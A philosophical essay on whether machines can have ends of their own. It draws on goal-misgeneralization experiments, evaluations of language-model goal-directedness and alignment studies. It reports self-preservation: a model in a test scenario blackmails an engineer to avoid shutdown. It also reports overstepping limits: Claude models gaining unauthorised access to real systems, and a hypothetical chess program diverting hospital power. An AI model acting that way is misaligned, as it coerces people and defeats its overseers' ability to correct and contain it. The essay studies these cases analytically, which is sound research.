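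It is hard to tell what "more than a computer" means. Suppose a laboratory builds a device from ordinary processors and memory, and one day it abandons its work for something nobody intended it to do. By Génova and Quintanilla Navarro's definitions it isn't a computer, though it contains only computer parts running ordinary instructions. If "more than a computer" just describes the new behaviour, the argument gives no reason to think that ordinary processors couldn't produce it. If the phrase means that the device needs some further ingredient, the definitions don't show that either. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro seem to intend the second meaning when they say that, if people really are self-determined, computational machines cannot become human.

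### Programs that change their goals

Some programs change their goals, as a delivery robot may when its battery runs low and it abandons a parcel to look for a charger. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro argue that such a program follows a higher-order goal, which determines when one lower goal should replace another, and that it cannot decide to stop selecting goals in this way. They argue similarly that robots that refuse some of their owners' orders do so because their programmers arranged the refusals.

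This is convincing about the delivery robot, but something similar seems true of people. A lawyer who leaves the law to become a nurse usually has a reason, such as wanting to be more useful. Perhaps she once chose to care about being useful. If she had a reason for that choice, it came from some other end, and we can ask whether she chose that one. Either the series never stops or it reaches an end she didn't choose. She might have chosen for no reason, but then her choice looks like the randomness that the authors say isn't freedom. They recognise that self-chosen ends may be arbitrary but don't solve the problem.

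They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on hard choices, and her work suggests an answer. Chang thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice between two options, a person can commit to one and so create a new reason for it. This may be the best account of choosing an end. Yet a program could break a tie at random and give the chosen option extra weight from then on, so we would need to know what a person's commitment adds.

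If an unchosen highest goal stops the robot from being self-determined, it probably stops the lawyer too. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro could accept this, because their conclusion about people is conditional. But they would then have no clear example of a self-determined being.

### A person inside a program

Suppose engineers write a program to simulate a particular woman's brain in complete detail. The simulated woman takes up the cello, gets bored and decides to learn Greek. The program's purpose is still to simulate her accurately, and an accurate simulation includes her boredom. If there really is someone in the simulation, she has purposes that the engineers never gave the program, and the program can satisfy Hill's definition throughout.

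Génova and Quintanilla Navarro come close to this case when they discuss machines that imitate people in the Turing test. They find it puzzling that a machine could have the goal of imitating a being with no prior goal, and they ask how anyone could specify unspecific behaviour. They think a machine could mimic *typical* human behaviour, but say that an individual may not behave typically. However, a simulation doesn't need a specification of the behaviour it will produce. Meteorologists give a weather model the present state of the atmosphere and rules for how that state changes, then run it to find out where the storms will be.

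Their reply to another objection also helps the case for the simulated woman. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved that, under certain assumptions, if the past does not fix experimenters' choices, it does not fix the responses of the particles they measure either. Someone might infer that computers are free because their particles are, but Génova and Quintanilla Navarro answer that a computer's design keeps any such freedom from affecting the calculation. They compare the computer to the teams at Bletchley Park, which worked as a computer only because their members suppressed individual initiative.

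This is a good answer, but it allows the parts of a system to have a freedom that the whole lacks. Turing and his colleagues gave the procedure its purpose, but a codebreaker could follow it exactly and still have goals of her own, such as marrying in the spring. If a real person can take part in a computation and still have her own purposes, the derivation gives no reason why a simulated person couldn't.

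The best reply is probably that the simulation contains nobody. A simulated woman may not want anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Génova would presumably say this, given his view that natural science cannot explain consciousness. But then his case against the simulated woman depends on a theory of consciousness, which the definitions of algorithm and freedom do not supply. He could also say that the engineers determined her purposes when they set the program's starting state. But in that sense, genes and upbringing also determined the original woman's purposes, unless she had some freedom that the simulation leaves out.

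### Freedom without self-chosen ends

Compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if everything they do is determined, deny that freedom requires self-chosen ends. Hume took this view in his *Enquiry* of 1748. Roughly, people are free when nothing, such as a locked door, prevents them from doing what they want, wherever their wants came from. A father who never chose to love his daughter can freely sit up with her when she is ill, and it is hard to see how being able to switch off his love would make him freer.

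Génova and Quintanilla Navarro reply that freedom ordinarily means more than the ability to act on one's desires. They point to experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and others, in which brain activity leading to a voluntary movement began before subjects were aware of deciding to move. Some people concluded that freedom is an illusion, which they could hardly have done if they had meant only the ability to act on one's desires. This is some evidence about how people use the word, but it doesn't show that the more demanding kind of freedom is the kind worth caring about, or that anyone has it.

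If the compatibilists are right, A ⇒ ¬S is unaffected, because Génova and Quintanilla Navarro define S as self-determination. But we could no longer call the chess machine unfree *merely* because its makers chose its goal. A compatibilist might still argue that the machine doesn't want anything and so isn't free.

### Organisms that maintain themselves

Intrinsic purpose, such as the bacterium's in swimming towards sugar, does not depend on choice. Nahas traces the idea to Aristotle and to Kant, who thought that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others. Nicholson (2013) gives a modern version in *Organisms*. The parts of an organism produce, repair and replace one another, and he thinks the organism's activity serves to maintain this organisation. A machine depends on people to build and mend it, and it works for their benefit. In an example Nicholson borrows from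 the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, but the pump in an air conditioner circulates fluid for the good of its owner or maker.

Some machines behave as if they had purposes of their own. A homing torpedo corrects its course towards a target, and the early cyberneticists, who studied feedback in animals and machines, concluded that it was purposive in the same sense as an animal. Nicholson answers that behaviour can be evidence of a purpose but cannot constitute one. In the eighteenth century, Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that ate grain and later excreted. An examination after his death showed that the excrement had been loaded beforehand and did not come from the grain.

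Nicholson looks instead at what happens when the activity stops. A thermostat still exists after someone switches it off, whereas an organism that stops maintaining itself falls apart. This test is too strict as it stands, because laboratories keep bacteria frozen for years, with almost no metabolism, and the bacteria grow again after thawing. Nicholson could say that freezing only pauses an organisation the bacteria had built and maintained themselves. That seems reasonable, but it means the continuous activity he emphasises isn't strictly necessary.

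For Nicholson, an organism's origin does not matter. If biologists built a self-maintaining cell from scratch, it would still act on its own behalf. His criterion therefore classifies some robots, as well as bacteria, differently from Génova's.

| Case | Does it have purposes because it maintains itself? | Does it choose its own ends? |
|---|---|---|
| A bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | No |
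| A robot vacuum cleaner | No | No |
| A mining robot that makes and replaces all its own parts but cannot stop mining | Probably | No |
| A robot that can reject its goals and adopt new ones but relies on technicians for repairs | No | Yes |

The mining robot is a difficult case for Génova. On his account it is simply a machine with a given purpose, yet damage would be bad for it much as injury is bad for an animal. Nicholson can say that the robot has both kinds of purpose. He notes that people give extra functions to the animals they domesticate, and the robot would be rather like a carthorse, which digests hay for its own benefit while also pulling a cart for its owner.

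The robot that needs technicians poses a problem for Nicholson. If it gave up its job to study birdsong and argued with anyone who tried to stop it, we would probably say that studying birdsong was the robot's own purpose. It would be odd to deny this just because someone else had to replace its worn-out joints. Self-maintenance may explain how things can be good or bad for a bacterium without being necessary for every purpose.

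Organisms also do things that don't keep them alive. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. Nicholson answers that reproduction continues the same organisation in the offspring. Nahas's broader account fits the salmon more easily, because it describes organisms as pursuing a way of life that coordinates many activities over the whole life cycle. A hunger striker is harder to explain on either account. The strike damages the body, and the striker may leave no descendants and may have given up an earlier way of life to join the strike. Génova's idea that people can set their own ends seems to describe this case better than self-maintenance does.

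### Drawings in a cave

Lavazza (2018), in *Human Beings and Robots*, looks for what distinguishes human purposes without requiring that people choose all of them. He agrees that present robots get their purposes from their builders, but expects learning machines to find sub-purposes that nobody coded. Programs told to make a group happy might settle on different ideas of happiness, one promoting wealth and another spirituality. A computer whose goal was to win at chess might divert a city's electricity, including the hospitals' supply, to power extra memory. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro could accept both examples, since each program still serves its original goal. But the chess example shows how little we may be able to predict about a machine's behavior from its goal.

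Lavazza uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Hans Jonas to show what sets humans apart. Astronauts land on an unknown planet and want to know whether its inhabitants are comparable to human beings. They can't judge by physical resemblance, but they find drawings of local creatures in a cave. Even crude drawings would be enough evidence, because whoever made them produced something with no immediate practical use and deliberately kept only the features that seemed significant. Lavazza concludes that people can act for symbolic ends that go beyond biological needs.

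Génova grants that machines are better than people at detecting and reproducing likenesses, and that they can copy an artist's style. So the ability to make a picture can't be what separates people from machines. Image generators make pictures for anyone who types a request, so the astronauts would have to know whether somebody had asked for the drawings before they could reach Jonas's conclusion. They would then need to know whether the artist had a purpose of its own, which is what the drawings were supposed to reveal.

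Lavazza admits that he has no strict criterion. He thinks people recognise human purposes by family resemblance, without necessary and sufficient conditions, and he says intelligent machines lack such purposes "for now". Génova and Quintanilla Navarro say the problem affects computers of every era. This largely follows from their definitions, under which a machine that began to draw for its own reasons would no longer be a computer.

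## What the argument implies about the goals of AI systems

Developers build most current AI systems by choosing a score and letting a learning procedure adjust a huge number of values inside the system until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing the system line by line. Génova's view allows for such systems. Atienza (2021), in *Artificial intelligence*, reports that at a meeting in November 2021 Génova defined artificial intelligence as a computer-based system that takes in information from its environment and finds "non-explicitly programmed solutions to given problems". The system's makers set the problem, though its solution may surprise them. Whether a trained system actually works on that problem depends on what we call its goal.

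### Five meanings of "goal"

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to deal with customers' complaints. At least five things could count as its goal:

- The *intended purpose* is what the makers want the system for. The company wants the chatbot to solve customers' problems.
- The *training objective* is the quantity that the learning procedure adjusts the system to increase or reduce. It might be the average rating that customers give after a conversation.
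- The *behavioural goal* is the outcome that best predicts what the system does. If the chatbot promises refunds that never arrive, "get a good rating" predicts its behaviour better than "solve the problem".
- A *represented goal* is a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and helps steer the system towards it.
- A *chosen end* is one that the system has adopted for itself and could have rejected.

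Génova's argument concerns the intended purpose, which every machine has by his definition, and the chosen end, which no machine can have. The training objective also comes from the makers, but it can differ from what they want. For example, a company that wants problems solved may train its system on ratings only because solved problems are harder to count. The argument does not establish what the behavioural goal or the represented goal will be, and these matter most to anyone who has to predict what the system will do.

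### Purpose as feedback and purpose as prediction

Other writers have defined purpose by what a thing does, without reference to its maker. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They thought this required negative feedback, in which the thing uses its remaining distance from the goal to correct its movement, as a homing torpedo does.

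They denied that a clock is purposeful in this sense, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. This is compatible with Génova's view, although it sounds like the opposite, because a clock has an intended purpose but no behavioural goal. The 1943 definition has trouble with goals whose object doesn't exist. People who dig for treasure on an island where nobody buried any are acting purposefully, but there is no treasure for them to get closer to.

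Dennett's intentional stance avoids this difficulty. Someone who takes the stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A person playing a chess computer can't follow its circuits but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett thinks that if such predictions work reliably enough, the thing really has beliefs and desires, in the only sense in which anything does. Génova could accept these predictions and still deny that the computer set its own ends.

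A common worry about the intentional stance is that we can apply it to almost anything, including a stone that "wants" to reach the ground. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a test that partly answers it, by comparing how well goals and simple rules predict a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R  
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d

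Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule beforehand. If p_agent is larger on average, the system counts as goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths took the shortest route to where the goal had been in training, although the goal was now somewhere else. These paths had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goals and 30 under the rules, so they were about eight million times as probable under the goals. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the rules fitted slightly better, with 69 against 72 for the goals.

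By this test, a system can have a goal that nobody intended, and we can detect it without asking the maker. The authors admit that the sums quickly become impossible to compute for anything complicated, and that sensible weights are hard to choose.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

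Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong thing.

The agents still collected many coins, because coins were often in their way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by varying the training, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could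 find them elsewhere.

Neither Génova nor Langosco and colleagues make the comparison, but this agent raises the same puzzle as the device in the attic. Suppose someone finds it on an old hard drive and watches it play. There are again three possibilities:

- The makers wanted it to collect coins, and it is faulty.
- The makers wanted it to run to the right, and it works perfectly.
- The makers wanted something else, and it may not matter to them whether the agent is any good at the game.

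The agent's movements fit all three. Its makers, Langosco and colleagues, were in fact trying to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so the agent served their purpose even though it failed as a coin collector. Génova is right that nobody could learn this just by watching it run.

Experiments can, however, reveal a good deal about the agent's behavioural goal. "Run to the right" and "run to the wall" predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. Asking the maker, as Génova recommends for the attic device, would have been less useful here, because someone who learned that only coins earned points would probably have expected the agent to look for coins.

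Looking inside the agent could also have misled them. It contained a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the part that chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. Anyone who relied on these estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

### Goals in language models

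People can give a language model a goal in ordinary words, which makes it easier to ask how far the model pursues that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, and a model averages 16 cm but could average 17 cm if it used its abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them. To estimate the average a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested the necessary abilities separately.

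In one study, eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, and each task was run 30 times. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Every model took fewer readings per block in this task than when it only had to measure. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one once and built a poor pair of towers. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models were available in early 2025, and later ones may do better.

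The goal in this study is a given purpose, set by the person who writes the prompt. Everitt and colleagues did not test for goals the models might have acquired in training, such as keeping answers short, but they note that such goals could compete with careful measurement. A machine can apparently fail to use its full abilities toward a given goal without having chosen a different one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for something closer to a represented goal. They gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a map of a grid and had it move one square at a time towards a goal square. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. Even in the largest grids, its estimate of the goal's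 position was on average less than two steps from the true position. About 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map, so many of its mistakes may have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from the lack of a goal.

A model can represent where the goal square is without representing it as somewhere to go, just as someone watching the game can know where the goal is without trying to reach it. To show that the internal map guides the model's moves, researchers would need to alter the map and see the moves change accordingly. When Arghal and colleagues tried this, altering a single layer of the network had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and they consider it an open question whether the map causes the moves.

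They also found a sign of a behavioural goal that nobody had put in the prompt. In some grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in agents that earned rewards only for opening chests. After training in mazes where keys were scarce, the agents went out of their way to collect every key in mazes where half the keys were useless.

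### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, quote the reasoning of a model that turned to blackmail. It wrote that its primary goal was to serve American interests, that a shutdown would end its ability to do so, and that the affair gave it leverage. If this reasoning is a fair guide to what happened, the model used blackmail as a means to a goal it already had and didn't need an end of its own.

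Kutasov and colleagues tried to remove such behaviour from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of examples one-tenth the size reduced it to about 1%, even though the assistant in them only advised people facing dilemmas and faced none itself. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

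These results mostly concern the behavioural goal, and they show that this goal is hard to identify from one kind of test. Training a model on close copies of the dilemmas improved its scores on them but did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate audits. Two models might both refuse to blackmail anyone in the test and still behave differently elsewhere.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, likewise writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its makers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also worries that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and wants researchers to inspect the models' internal activity directly. This would include looking for goals represented in that activity.

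A model that explains why blackmail is wrong might be questioning its goals, which Génova thinks a machine cannot do. Kutasov and colleagues print the reasoning of a retrained model that considers five options and decides to accept being shut down, because a conflict with its current goals doesn't justify unethical resistance. Génova could answer, as he does about robots that refuse orders, that the makers arranged this, and there is good evidence that they did. Anthropic based the advice examples on its constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote the answers to fit that document, misbehaviour rose to 19%. But children also learn from other people why blackmail is wrong, and we don't usually deny that their reasons are their own.

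### Could evolving machines acquire new ends?

Nobody programmed human beings with their ends, so perhaps machines could acquire ends as our ancestors did. Javier Sánchez-Cañizares, a physicist and theologian at the University of Navarra who was the other speaker at the 2021 meeting, considers this possibility in *Is Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Evolution?* He starts from Génova's definition of a machine and asks whether machines that evolve could develop ends different from the ones their designers gave them. He grants that this is logically possible but doubts that evolution gives us reason to expect it.

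One of his complaints is that people expect too much of unlimited time, which he compares to the mistake Lord Kelvin criticised in the first evolutionists. The comparison is awkward because Kelvin greatly underestimated the age of the Earth, and evolution had far more time than he allowed. A critic can add that evolution needed only a finite time to produce human beings. But this doesn't show that a computer could do the same in a practical amount of time, so Sánchez-Cañizares is right to distrust confident predictions.

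Génova also infers from Chaitin's result about randomness that no algorithm can reproduce evolution. But evolution doesn't require anyone to prove that its variations are random. Dog breeders select among mutations without proving that they're random, and a program could take its variations from a physical source of noise.

Génova's more interesting reason for doubt is that nobody could specify human ends beforehand and program them, because people fit their earlier ends into later ones, in circumstances that arise only as they live. He thinks programmers can give machines only a "pseudo-creativity", random variation within a limited range aimed at a specific result.

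A critic can agree that nobody could write human ends into a program, because neither training nor evolution requires anyone to write them in. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right during training, without anyone programming it to. Langosco and colleagues compare it with human beings, who tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for reproductive success. Sánchez-Cañizares also argues that human freedom depends on immaterial knowledge. If so, machines made only of matter presumably couldn't have that freedom, but a critic may well reject the premise.

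Finally, he argues that machines left to evolve would return to nature and so would no longer be artificial. Like Génova and Quintanilla Navarro's similar claim about robots, this affects what we should call such machines, not whether they could exist.

Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, agrees that current learning systems have goals that are imposed from outside and unrelated to any need to keep themselves in existence. But Veloz thinks several routes could lead to artificial systems with intrinsic goals, including evolutionary algorithms and systems that regulate their own internal condition. One existing example is the xenobot, a cluster of amphibian cells that moves and manipulates objects without any external control circuit. If these routes worked, the results might resemble bacteria more than people, since evolution has produced vast numbers of organisms but, as far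 as we know, very few that question their goals.

### Unwanted outcomes without chosen ends

Génova and Sánchez-Cañizares warned at the meeting that an uncontrolled machine is dangerous. A machine can be dangerous even if it doesn't choose its own ends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. We don't need to decide whether Claude has ends of its own to see that the testers had not wanted anyone to break into real systems.

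At the 2021 meeting, Génova said that the first thing to consider in judging an artificial intelligence ethically is what it was designed to do. This is a good place to start, since a program for forging signatures is objectionable even if it works perfectly. But a system designed for a good purpose can still do something else, so its makers also need to test it in situations unlike those in its training.

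Atienza, whose article often merges the two speakers' views, also reports that a system can modify itself but will always do so with its programmer's ends "in mind". This may be true of a program whose makers wrote a higher-order goal into it. But it doesn't fit what training produced in the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the right even though only coins earned points.

The article also states that a machine isn't free and so can't be responsible for what it does. If so, the makers of a trained system can't pass the blame to the machine, but they may say that they didn't want or expect what it did. Dog owners sometimes say the same about a bite. We may still blame them if they let the dog loose without finding out how it behaves around strangers.
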